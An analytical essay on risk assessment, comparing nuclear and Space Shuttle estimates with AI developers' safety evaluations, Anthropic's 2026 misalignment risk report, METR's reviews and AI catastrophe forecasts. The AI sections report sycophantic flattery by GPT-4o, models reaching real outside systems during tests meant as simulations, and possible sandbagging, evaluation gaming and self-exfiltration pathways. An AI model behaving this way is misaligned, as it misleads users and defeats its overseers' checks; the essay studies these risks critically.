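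### Comparing the estimates with the record

Analysts can check meltdown estimates against what happened, but the result depends heavily on what they count. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* notes that the accident came after about 400 reactor-years of commercial operation in the United States (one reactor-year is one reactor running for a year) and finds it consistent with WASH-1400's probability for a release of that size. For a core melt of any kind, WASH-1400's rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year implies a 2% chance of at least one in 400 reactor-years. At the upper end of its error range, 1 in 4,000, the chance is about 10%. If the true rate were 12 times lower than WASH-1400's, as the industry reviewers thought most likely, the chance would be only about 1 in 600.

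The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, about 5,000 of them in the United States. The table shows how unlikely the record of meltdowns would be if WASH-1400's estimate applied to every reactor and meltdowns happened independently.

| What counts as one event | Number so far | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|
| A meltdown in the United States | 1 | 22% |
| An accident anywhere, leaving out Chernobyl | 2 | 26% |
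| An accident anywhere | 3 | 8% |
| A melted reactor anywhere | 5 | 0.4% |

The estimate has arguably held up fairly well against the number of accidents, but the number of melted reactors implies either that it was much too low or that meltdowns aren't independent. Fukushima showed that they aren't independent. The record would look worse if it included early experimental designs that suffered partial meltdowns, such as the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966.

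There are good reasons for each exclusion. Chernobyl was a Soviet design that WASH-1400 never covered. Fukushima began with a natural disaster, and Bartel says WASH-1400 studied only accidents that began inside a plant running at full power. But if analysts exclude every accident that their model didn't cover, they can't use the record to find what the model omits. In *Disowning Fukushima* (2014), the sociologist John Downer similarly argues that nuclear authorities protected the credibility of risk assessment by explaining why the accident shouldn't count against it.

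The operating record is also too short to test the lowest estimates. The company that designed the AP1000, a newer reactor, puts its risk of core damage at about 1 in 2 million per year. At that rate, 400 AP1000s would average one case of core damage about every 5,000 years.

### Whether analysis can find every failure

Downer has a deeper objection to such estimates. *737-Cabriolet* (2011) discusses a 1988 Aloha Airlines flight on which a large section of the cabin roof tore off in midair and a flight attendant died. Boeing's engineers had expected a crack in the aircraft's skin to cause only a small tear that would release the pressure safely, and their tests had supported this. But on the old airliner, many tiny cracks near the rivets joined into one long tear.

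Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one that happens because a reasonable belief turns out to be false. He argues that every test and calculation depends on assumptions about what matters, that some of these will be wrong, and that nobody can be sure in advance which. More careful analysis would therefore make such accidents rarer but never eliminate them. If he is right, analysts can't meet Lewis and colleagues' request to show beforehand that whatever they omitted is small.

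In his later book *Rational Accidents*, Downer explains that airliners are nevertheless so safe because airlines have flown huge numbers of similar aircraft, investigators have studied the crashes, and manufacturers have changed their designs slowly enough for the lessons to carry over. He thinks reactors can't become as reliable this way because there are too few of them and they differ too much.

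The argument is convincing about airliners, but neither Three Mile Island nor Fukushima is a good example of an epistemic accident, because in both cases somebody had already written down the danger. Searching harder for unknown failures wouldn't have helped much where managers hadn't dealt with the known ones.

The engineer George Apostolakis, who later became an NRC commissioner, defended the practice in *How Useful Is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2004). He concedes that assessments deal badly with human errors during an accident, software failures, safety culture, and mistakes in design and manufacturing. But analysts who work through thousands of combinations of failures are more likely to notice complicated interactions, and they can show which combinations contribute most to the risk. Apostolakis thinks responsible organizations use the results as only one input to a decision, alongside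 safety margins and engineering judgment.

Downer and Apostolakis disagree, but both think that a calculation alone can't establish that a plant is safe. Apostolakis's defense depends on people treating the estimate as one input among several. The WASH-1400 summary didn't encourage that when it compared the risk from reactors to the risk from meteors. Apostolakis also lists software, human error and safety culture among the method's weak spots. These are a large part of what could go wrong at an AI developer, so his list is a problem for anyone who wants to copy the method for AI.

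### Estimates for the Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman helped investigate the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In an appendix to the official report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the lower ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

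The managers' figure didn't come from a fault tree. Bartel says NASA had begun to move away from fault trees after early results proved very uncertain. In a memoir, Feynman recalled asking three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that an engine failure would doom a flight. The engineers all answered around 1 in 200 or 1 in 300. The manager first wrote that nobody could quantify it, then gave 1 in 100,000 when Feynman pressed him. NASA had no detailed risk model for the shuttle, so its false confidence can't have come from trusting one.

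*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, lists estimates of the chance of losing the crew on a space shuttle flight. In 1982, a few years before the *Challenger* accident, an outside firm used engineering judgment and put the chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later, an analyst at another outside firm relied more on data and got about 1 in 35. NASA's own estimates ranged from 1 in 131 in 1995 to 1 in 234 in 1998, and from 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 after it lost *Columbia* in 2003. The shuttle program ended in 2011, having lost two crews in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

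The early flights were more dangerous than the average suggests. For *Shuttle Risk Progression*, a NASA team used 30 years of experience to estimate the risk at each past launch, which they put at about 1 in 12 for the first flight. If the risk had stayed at that level, NASA would have had only a 12% chance of safely completing the 24 flights before *Challenger*. Either NASA was lucky or the estimate is somewhat too high. It could be too high because the team knew about both disasters when they built the model.

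The risk fell unevenly. Repairs after *Challenger* reduced it by about 40%. In 1998, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external fuel tank, and more foam began to break off and hit the shuttle. That change raised the risk by about 80%. In 2003 a piece of foam punctured *Columbia*'s wing, and the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth.

In a 1990 report for NASA, Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck estimated that 15% of the tiles in the shuttle's heat shield accounted for about 85% of the risk from tile failure, and they recommended securing the insulation that might break off and damage the tiles. The foam that later destroyed *Columbia* was insulation of this kind, but it hit a different part of the heat shield, the front edge of the wing. As at Three Mile Island, the analysts had identified the kind of danger but not exactly how it would happen.

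### A margin for unknown risks

Benjamin and colleagues propose that engineers allow for risks missing from their models, as they already allow for extra weight and cost. NASA routinely requires contractors to keep some money in reserve, which is sensible given that the shuttle program cost 4.6 times its original estimate. But agencies that set a limit on the chance of a disaster have generally compared the calculated risk directly with that limit, without allowing for risks the model left out.

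The proposed correction uses the ratio of the actual risk to the risk from known causes. Call it K. Then

actual risk = K × calculated risk

and a system meets its safety limit only if

calculated risk ≤ limit / K.

Benjamin and colleagues estimated K for the shuttle by taking NASA's retrospective model and removing what engineers had learned from the two disasters. Just before *Challenger*, K was about five, meaning that the risk estimated with hindsight was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found at the time. By the 87th flight, K had fallen to about three.

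Other rockets also suggest a large margin for new systems. Across 19 kinds of rocket, about 28% of the first few launches failed, four times the long-run rate of 7%. The early Atlas rocket failed in ten of its first 19 launches. Most of these rockets never had a risk assessment, so the ratio compares early failure rates with long-run ones and is only a rough guide to K.

Suppose that a new spacecraft must have no more than a 1 in 270 chance of killing its crew. With K at four, the engineers would have to calculate a risk of at most 1 in 1,080. If they calculated 1 in 500, the spacecraft would appear to pass comfortably, but the corrected estimate would be 1 in 125, more than twice the limit.

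This is a sensible improvement on assuming that K is one. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, likewise warn that known causes can be a small fraction of the total risk, especially in new systems. But when an analyst leaves out a danger, the calculated risk falls, and multiplying it by a fixed K makes the allowance for missing dangers smaller too. The formula for flawed arguments avoids this problem because the chance of a mistake adds to the total however small the original estimate is.

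Benjamin and colleagues also describe the causes of both shuttle disasters as underappreciated rather than unknown. Engineers knew before *Challenger* that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints could fail in the cold, and before *Columbia* that foam could damage the shuttle. People became overconfident because earlier flights had come back safely despite damage. Feynman pointed out that when hot gas burned a third of the way through an O-ring, NASA described the result as a safety factor of three, although the designers had never meant the O-rings to burn at all.

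### Whether AI developers can learn in the same way

Engineers in these industries corrected their estimates by running many similar machines, recording near misses and keeping designs stable long enough for the lessons to apply. AI developers have some of these advantages.

Many millions of people use the leading AI models, so a failure that happens once in a million conversations will show up quickly. But copies of a model are much more alike than two airliners are, and they all share the same flaws. A million safe conversations are therefore good evidence about ordinary use, but weak evidence about a rare situation that would make every copy fail together, as the 2011 tsunami disabled several reactors at Fukushima.

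Near misses are harder to record, because an AI failure can go unnoticed. A former ExxonMobil engineer wrote *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* for MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt work on superintelligence. The essay distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A driver notices a flat tire immediately but may not discover a flat spare until it's needed. The engineer worries that if developers train a model to pass tests for deception, it may learn to hide the deception, turning an evident failure into a hidden one. Jackson and colleagues similarly warn that language models can fail in ways that mask their errors.

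AI designs are much less stable than reactor or airliner designs. Developers release new models every few months, and each may have abilities that the last one lacked. Earlier models still provide some evidence, since analysts can borrow data from similar systems. Paté-Cornell gives the example of submarine reactors, which provided evidence about the first nuclear power plants. However, the change in the shuttle's foam nearly doubled its risk even though the rest of the design stayed the same, and a new AI model usually differs much more from the last one.

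Rocket builders also learned by losing rockets, usually with nobody on board. AI developers can learn that way from failures that do limited damage, such as a model that deletes a customer's files, but they can't estimate K for a catastrophe by letting catastrophes happen and counting them.

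## What AI developers measure before release and what they have missed

AI developers sometimes learn from failures that cause limited damage, and OpenAI has described one such failure in detail. In April 2025 the company released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), published on May 2, explains how the update got through the company's tests.

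### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI evaluated every update on math, coding, personality and general usefulness. It also ran safety evaluations, mostly to test for misuse by malicious users, and a bad result there could stop a launch. Experienced staff talked to the model in what the company informally called "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version while others kept the old one. It looked at users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers they preferred, and how they used the product.

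The April update combined several changes, such as better use of memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial alone. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

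The combined model's evaluations still generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, although staff had discussed the risk for a while and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The expert testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy either. Some worried more about the change in tone and style, and some said the model felt slightly off.

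So OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good numbers because of a few people's impressions. The company released the update because of positive signals from users, and finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

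OpenAI now considers the launch a mistake. It promised to add sycophancy evaluations and to give hands-on testing more weight. It also said problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality would now be grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It would let some users volunteer for an earlier round of testing, announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

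### Whether the metrics overrode the testers

To critics of quantified risk assessment, this looks like a case of metrics overriding judgment, and OpenAI describes the choice in almost those words. The company had numbers for the users' approval but only verbal descriptions of the testers' unease. Experiments find that people in this situation tend to give more weight to whatever has a number, a tendency called quantification fixation.

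A simpler explanation is that OpenAI lacked a measurement of sycophancy, a failure mode that was known but unmodeled. If so, the company needed more quantification, because managers who trusted numbers might have stopped the launch if they had seen a bad sycophancy score.

A bad sycophancy score could easily have failed to block the launch. OpenAI says it had used its evaluations of misbehavior such as hallucination and deception more to track overall progress than to block launches. Similarly, before the Three Mile Island accident, American regulators had estimates showing that small leaks mattered, and they did little about them.

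The A/B test was also a weaker check than it seemed. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up ratings, then used the same kind of rating to help judge whether the update was an improvement. If users reward flattery, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and the same kind of rating then makes that change look like an improvement. A reactor whose main and backup pumps share a power supply has a similar weakness. The testers' impressions didn't depend on what users enjoyed, which was a good reason to take them seriously despite their vague wording.

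But hindsight makes the testers' warning look stronger than it was. Suppose testers find 40% of updates slightly off, including all of the 5% that have a serious fault. A complaint would then mean a one in eight chance of a serious fault, and only some managers would delay a launch over that risk. OpenAI gives no figures for how often its testers have such doubts or how often they turn out to be right.

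The form of the evidence may not have mattered much, either. Popularity with users is commercially valuable, so OpenAI might have acted on evidence of it even if that evidence had come as enthusiastic letters.

OpenAI wrote its account a week after the launch, when it knew how things had turned out, and it had an interest in presenting the failure as fixable. But it had no obvious reason to invent the detail that it discounted its own experts, so that is probably accurate. The case is therefore good evidence that favorable metrics can outweigh a qualitative warning in a real release decision. It doesn't show how often this happens, because companies have little reason to publish accounts of vague warnings they ignored without consequences.

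The case also doesn't show that measurement reduced the testers' influence over time, as crowding out would require. OpenAI doesn't describe an earlier period when it made such decisions without metrics. Afterwards, it promised both a new metric and more influence for the testers.

### How Anthropic grades catastrophic risk

OpenAI could reverse its update once users noticed the problem. Developers can't rely on reversing a failure afterward if it might be catastrophic, so some now write out an argument about the danger in advance. The most elaborate public example is Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which is 186 pages long and covers the company's models up to July 15.

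It assesses three threats. The first is misalignment in high-stakes settings, which roughly means that a model with enough access to do serious harm acts in ways a fully informed person would find clearly objectionable. The other two are the automation of research and development, and help with making chemical or biological weapons.

Many possible harms fall outside these categories. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, Zvi Mowshowitz finds it odd that cyberattacks are not among the core threats, though he understands the argument that they aren't catastrophic enough on their own. The misalignment threat excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. Mowshowitz thinks this is too narrow, because the recent OpenAI failures that led up to a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face did mostly incidental damage. A sycophantic chatbot wouldn't normally fall under any of the three categories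 either.

For misalignment, Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe. For example, a model might hide flaws in code to help its successors, copy itself to computers outside the company, or undermine decisions in a major government. Anthropic then divides the risk from these pathways into misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear in a broad range of situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. It treats each part as a product:

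risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

This is structured like a bottom-up estimate, but Anthropic states the likelihoods in words rather than numbers. It argues, for instance, that severe, widespread misalignment is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed, and that if it has, somebody is "somewhat likely" to prevent the harm. Critics can then dispute a particular step. Mowshowitz rejects the second claim, arguing that a company that hasn't detected a problem probably hasn't dealt with it.

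Words are hard to multiply, however, because two readings that both seem reasonable can give very different results. If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means that people prevent 60% of the harm, leaving 40%, the product is 0.4%. If they mean 5% and 50%, the product is 2.5%, about six times as large.

The eight pathways could also be the wrong ones, which Anthropic addresses in a separate claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient". Suppose the pathways have a combined risk of 2 in 10,000. If they account for 90% of the total risk, the total is about 2.2 in 10,000, but if they account for only 20%, it is 10 in 10,000. The second case is plausible, since NASA's researchers estimated the same fivefold ratio of total to modeled risk for the space shuttle just before the *Challenger* accident.

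Mowshowitz considers the list useful but not sufficient. He compares it to a test set in machine learning, which shows how well a system handles new problems only if its builders kept those problems out of its training. Anthropic chose its eight pathways and then prepared for them, so its success against them may be weak evidence of how well it would handle a ninth that it didn't think of.

Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to work against the company without being caught. It acknowledges that many of its later claims would fail if this one were false, and it lists that possibility among the limitations of its analysis, along with sudden changes in ability as models grow.

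### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic began this series with a trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 the company raised its grade for misalignment to "low". According to Mowshowitz, the company's argument still supported "very low" for the eight pathways, but it chose the higher grade out of caution because it had become less certain.

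This is a rough version of the correction that Ord and colleagues recommend, which is to raise a low risk estimate when the argument behind it is in doubt. It is a sensible use of a grade, and it counts against the idea that formal assessment always makes assessors complacent. But without figures, nobody can say whether one step up the scale is enough. The comparison over time is also inexact, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February called this threat "sabotage" and the company has since rewritten its definitions.

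Anthropic's February safety verdicts did not account for two problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models got into real outside systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. Anthropic found all four only in later reviews. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic downgraded one of the February verdicts after an eleven-month gap in its protections came to light.

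### Why METR agreed with the grade

The evaluation group METR published its opinion of the misalignment grade in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

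Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in giving the models good aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

That last doubt makes the grade much weaker evidence. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that the true risk is worse than "low". If Anthropic's methods would give a "low" grade to 90% of low-risk models and only 5% of more dangerous ones, seeing that grade should reduce the outsider's estimate from 20% to about 1%. If the methods would instead give 60% of the more dangerous models a "low" grade, the same grade should reduce the estimate only to 14%.

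METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports followed a similar pattern. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic's risk grade partly because the models weren't very capable, and warned that the evaluations could miss some misaligned reasoning. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepted a grade of "very low but not negligible" for a later model, partly because the public had used it for weeks without a major incident, but found several of the supporting claims weak.

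METR was harsher about the February report's section on automated research. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions were poorly framed, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic's argument had overlooked the danger that AI might greatly speed up research before automating it completely. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the grade of "very low". It accepted the grade because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests.

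METR's agreement therefore gives less support to Anthropic's method than it seems to. The reviewers twice relied on evidence that emerged after a model's release, which a pre-release assessment can't use. Such evidence may never exist for some models, because the public can't discover faults in a model it doesn't use. The most capable model in the August report, which Anthropic calls Model 2, is for internal use only.

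A risk grade based on a model's limited abilities also holds only while those abilities stay limited. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR study of public models, conclude that abilities useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. According to a blog post titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based evaluations of these abilities have saturated, meaning models score so near the top that the results no longer show how good they are. Anthropic's risk grade for automated research was still "low", but there was less evidence to support it.

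METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low in July, but says that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. METR had much better access for this work than the public does, including to private data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outside expert who could see it might well have reached a different conclusion.

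### What a test score leaves out

Grades like these rest partly on evaluations, whose scores can differ a good deal from the behavior they are supposed to represent. A score based on single tries, for example, can make a model look more reliable than it is over repeated tries. If a model has a 97% chance of answering correctly on each try, and its errors are independent, it will get five in a row right about 86% of the time.

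The same arithmetic applies to dangerous behavior. If a model refuses a dangerous request 97% of the time, someone who asks 50 times has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once, again assuming the attempts are independent. A company can therefore report the 97% accurately and still tell readers little about the risk from a determined attacker.

Tests can understate what a model is able to do. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer published by the research institute MIRI, points out that an evaluation gives only a lower limit on a model's abilities. Users may later find better ways to draw out an ability, and a capable model may deliberately do badly. A score below a threshold is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a score above it is of danger.

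Training can also make evaluation scores a poor guide to a model's behavior. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught their models to game alignment evaluations. Mowshowitz also suspects a subtler effect, because developers know what they will measure and so tend to manage it. Models often suspect that they are being tested, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

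Evaluations are useful despite this. A developer could repeat each test many times and report how often the model fails at least once, but would still have to decide which behaviors to test.

### Critics who want more numbers

Collman and colleagues accuse AI developers of false confidence, which they attribute to too little quantification. They reviewed the safety frameworks that five companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published by March 2025. They argue that the companies list particular risks in these frameworks when they should estimate the total risk.

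Collman and colleagues compare AI development to walking through a minefield. Developers should avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and find a way not to step on the ones they can't detect yet. In their frameworks, developers attempt the first task, do worse at the second, and barely mention the third. The wording of the frameworks also obscures the limits of their testing. For example, Google DeepMind describes its safeguards for models that "pose" severe risks. Collman and colleagues think it should say "we assess to pose", because its tests might miss a severe risk.

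Collman and colleagues' best example is persuasion. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised a compelling case that no threat it had left out posed a substantial risk. In the same policy, it left out the danger from highly persuasive models because it didn't yet understand that danger well enough. They reply that poor understanding is no reason to think a danger is small. Anthropic could have left persuasion out if it had shown that the risk was below some stated percentage.

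They want developers to publish estimates of the risk from every source, including unknown ones, and to add them up. They expect people to dispute the figures, and see that as the purpose of publishing them. They also predict that honest figures would look bad enough to discourage investors and alarm politicians, and they think this is why companies avoid publishing any.

Developers have given several reasons for relying on grades and written arguments. Anthropic said it left out persuasion because the science was too immature. OpenAI said it let qualitative evidence block a launch because some problems aren't perfectly quantifiable yet. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts critics' complaints that Anthropic's revised policy dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't provide enough assurance about the risk. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive,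 defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

OpenAI's reason is the strongest, because a rule that only numbers can stop a launch would have excluded the one warning it had about GPT-4o. Immature science is a good reason not to give precise figures, but a developer that gave a wide range would show how little it knows more clearly than one that gave no figure. Flexibility is useful in a field that changes so quickly, but it also lets a company reinterpret a limit when it becomes inconvenient. Mowshowitz expects this to happen if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless.

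Collman and colleagues are less convincing about where the number for unknown dangers would come from. Forecasting panels do estimate the risk of AI catastrophe from any cause, but a company's guess about its own unknown risks would be difficult to check, and the company could easily pick a number that suits it. A modest version of the proposal seems more practical, in which a developer counts the serious problems that appeared in its models after release and reports how many were missing from its earlier assessments. That would give it some basis for setting an allowance for unknown risks, at least for ordinary failures.

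Since 2025, Anthropic has partly answered the essay. In its August report, it makes and defends an explicit claim about the pathways it didn't list. Earlier frameworks mostly didn't address such pathways. The defense may be weak, but critics now have a specific claim to dispute.

Cotra considers companies' claims about loss of control too vague to verify or disprove, so she would rather have outside investigators look for new evidence than audit those claims. They would invent ways to test different hypotheses about the risk and publish as much of the data as they could. This approach is better suited to unmodeled failures than publishing a probability, because the investigators aren't limited to the risks the company has listed. The redactions in METR's November assessment show how difficult publishing the data may be.

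### Staff, budgets and decisions

No public study seems to compare AI developers' safety staff, budgets or launch decisions before and after they adopted quantified frameworks, so there is no direct evidence that the frameworks drew these companies' attention away from failures nobody had modeled. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update comes closest. It describes one decision and the changes that followed, but includes no figures for staff or spending.

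Even good staff figures could be hard to interpret, because the companies have grown so fast. A developer might start with five people looking for new kinds of failure and ten running standard evaluations, and a few years later have ten looking for new failures and 60 running evaluations. The number of searchers would have doubled, but their share of the team would have fallen from a third to a seventh. This would be crowding out only if the company would have hired more searchers had it needed fewer people for evaluations.

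Launch decisions might be easier to study. OpenAI could count from its records how often expert testers objected to an update, and how often the objection delayed the launch, before and after May 2025.

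## Probability forecasts of AI catastrophe and their use in policy

AI developers mostly rate the risk of catastrophe in words, while forecasters give percentages. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which uses AI models as forecasters. The institute hoped to inform a debate in which human forecasts differ enormously. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades. The median expert on the institute's panel gives a 2% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050.

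### Forecasts made by AI models

AIRO uses the four models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, with only one from each model family. At launch they were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each week every model runs its own web searches, reads the sources it finds and submits probabilities with a short rationale, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The headline forecast is the unweighted median of the four probabilities, which is the average of the middle two.

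The institute defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, and an AI catastrophe as one whose proximate cause was AI. The table compares the models' forecasts of September 10 with the expert panel's answers to a similar question in May and June.

| By the end of | AI catastrophe: AI models | AI catastrophe: experts | Any catastrophe: AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
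| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% |

The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The middle two forecasts average 6% and neither can be above 7.5%, so three of the four models must have given at least 4.5%. The models come from only two companies and search the same web, so this agreement is weaker than it looks.

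A larger survey suggests that AI models may partly be repeating what people have written. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question, the middle 90% of their estimates ranged from 0% to 70%. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect an average of human opinion, shaped by how companies train the models.

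AIRO's models can look up the expert panel's forecasts, which makes them even less independent of human opinion. But they evidently didn't just copy the panel, since their 2050 figure is three times as high. Kauk also found that the same model's answers varied a good deal between runs, and that averaging five runs made them much more reliable. If AIRO's forecasts vary in the same way, someone who checks the dashboard every week could easily mistake random variation for news.

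AIRO also estimates how the risk would change if AI improved faster than expected. When each model assumed a result in the top quarter of its own forecast for the Epoch index, its probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4. These conditional forecasts probably deserve less trust than the others. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier the institute had found AI models significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones.

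### Routes that nobody has described

A top-down estimate formally includes routes to disaster that nobody has considered, but it doesn't help anyone find them. Suppose two forecasters both put the risk by 2050 at 2%. One assigns 1.9 percentage points to engineered pandemics and 0.1 to everything else. The other assigns 0.5 points to pandemics and 1.5 to something nobody has thought of yet. A government that believed the first would spend its money on controlling access to dangerous pathogens, and one that believed the second would spend more on open-ended testing, but publishing only the 2% total would hide this difference. Forecasters could fix part of this by stating what share of their probability lies outside the routes they can name, although nobody could check that share for a catastrophe.

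Forecasting does prompt some thinking about how AI could cause a disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The forecasters most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. The exercise ranked these already familiar dangers but didn't uncover new ones.

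The wording of a question can also exclude outcomes policymakers care about. If AI upset the military balance between two countries and they fought a nuclear war, AI might not count as the proximate cause. Some panelists thought AI was becoming so involved in every kind of catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it, while others disagreed.

The institute asked its panel when the US, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. In June, two days after the survey closed, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. This didn't count as a restriction under the institute's rules because Anthropic had already released the models, so a forecaster could have answered the question perfectly without giving any warning of the order.

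### Whether forecasting skill carries over

The institute trusts AIRO mainly because an AI model matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting ability. It describes AI forecasts as a supplement to human ones. Its research shows why skill on questions that resolve soon may not carry over to rare and distant events.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters for a tournament on threats to humanity. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The participants who did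 best on those questions were no more or less worried about long-term risks than those who did worst. The institute concluded that short-term accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose long-term estimates to believe.

The usual scoring method makes this harder. Under the Brier score, which squares errors, a forecaster who says f when the true chance is p does worse on average by

(f − p)²

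A forecaster who says 1% when the true chance is 0.01% has exaggerated the danger a hundredfold, but the error adds only about 0.0001 to their expected Brier score, where lower is better. Saying 60% when the true chance is 70% adds 0.01, about a hundred times as much. A tournament scored this way can therefore identify people who are good at ordinary questions without showing whether they exaggerate or understate rare disasters.

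Reaching 2031 without an AI catastrophe would give little evidence about which forecast was more accurate. If the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 is 0.47%, the world has a 99.5% chance of avoiding one, and if the chance is 2%, it has a 98% chance.

Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to check. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause the smaller kind of disaster by 2050, the median superforecaster gave 70%, and members of the public gave 35%. AIRO also forecasts harms of several sizes, so researchers will be able to check some of its figures. Accurate forecasts of smaller harms would be some reason to trust the forecasts of larger ones, but only if large disasters happen in roughly the same ways as small ones.

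### How well forecasters have anticipated AI

Forecasts of AI progress have a poor record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd estimates that someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

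Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a large survey expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics around 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026. Participants in the institute's tournament also underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

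These misses are less independent than they look in a long list. Faster progress in AI would raise test scores, mathematical results and revenue together, so forecasters may have made one large mistake instead of many. Todd also sits on the institute's expert panel and scored his own forecasts as well as the others', although he judged his own harshly. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

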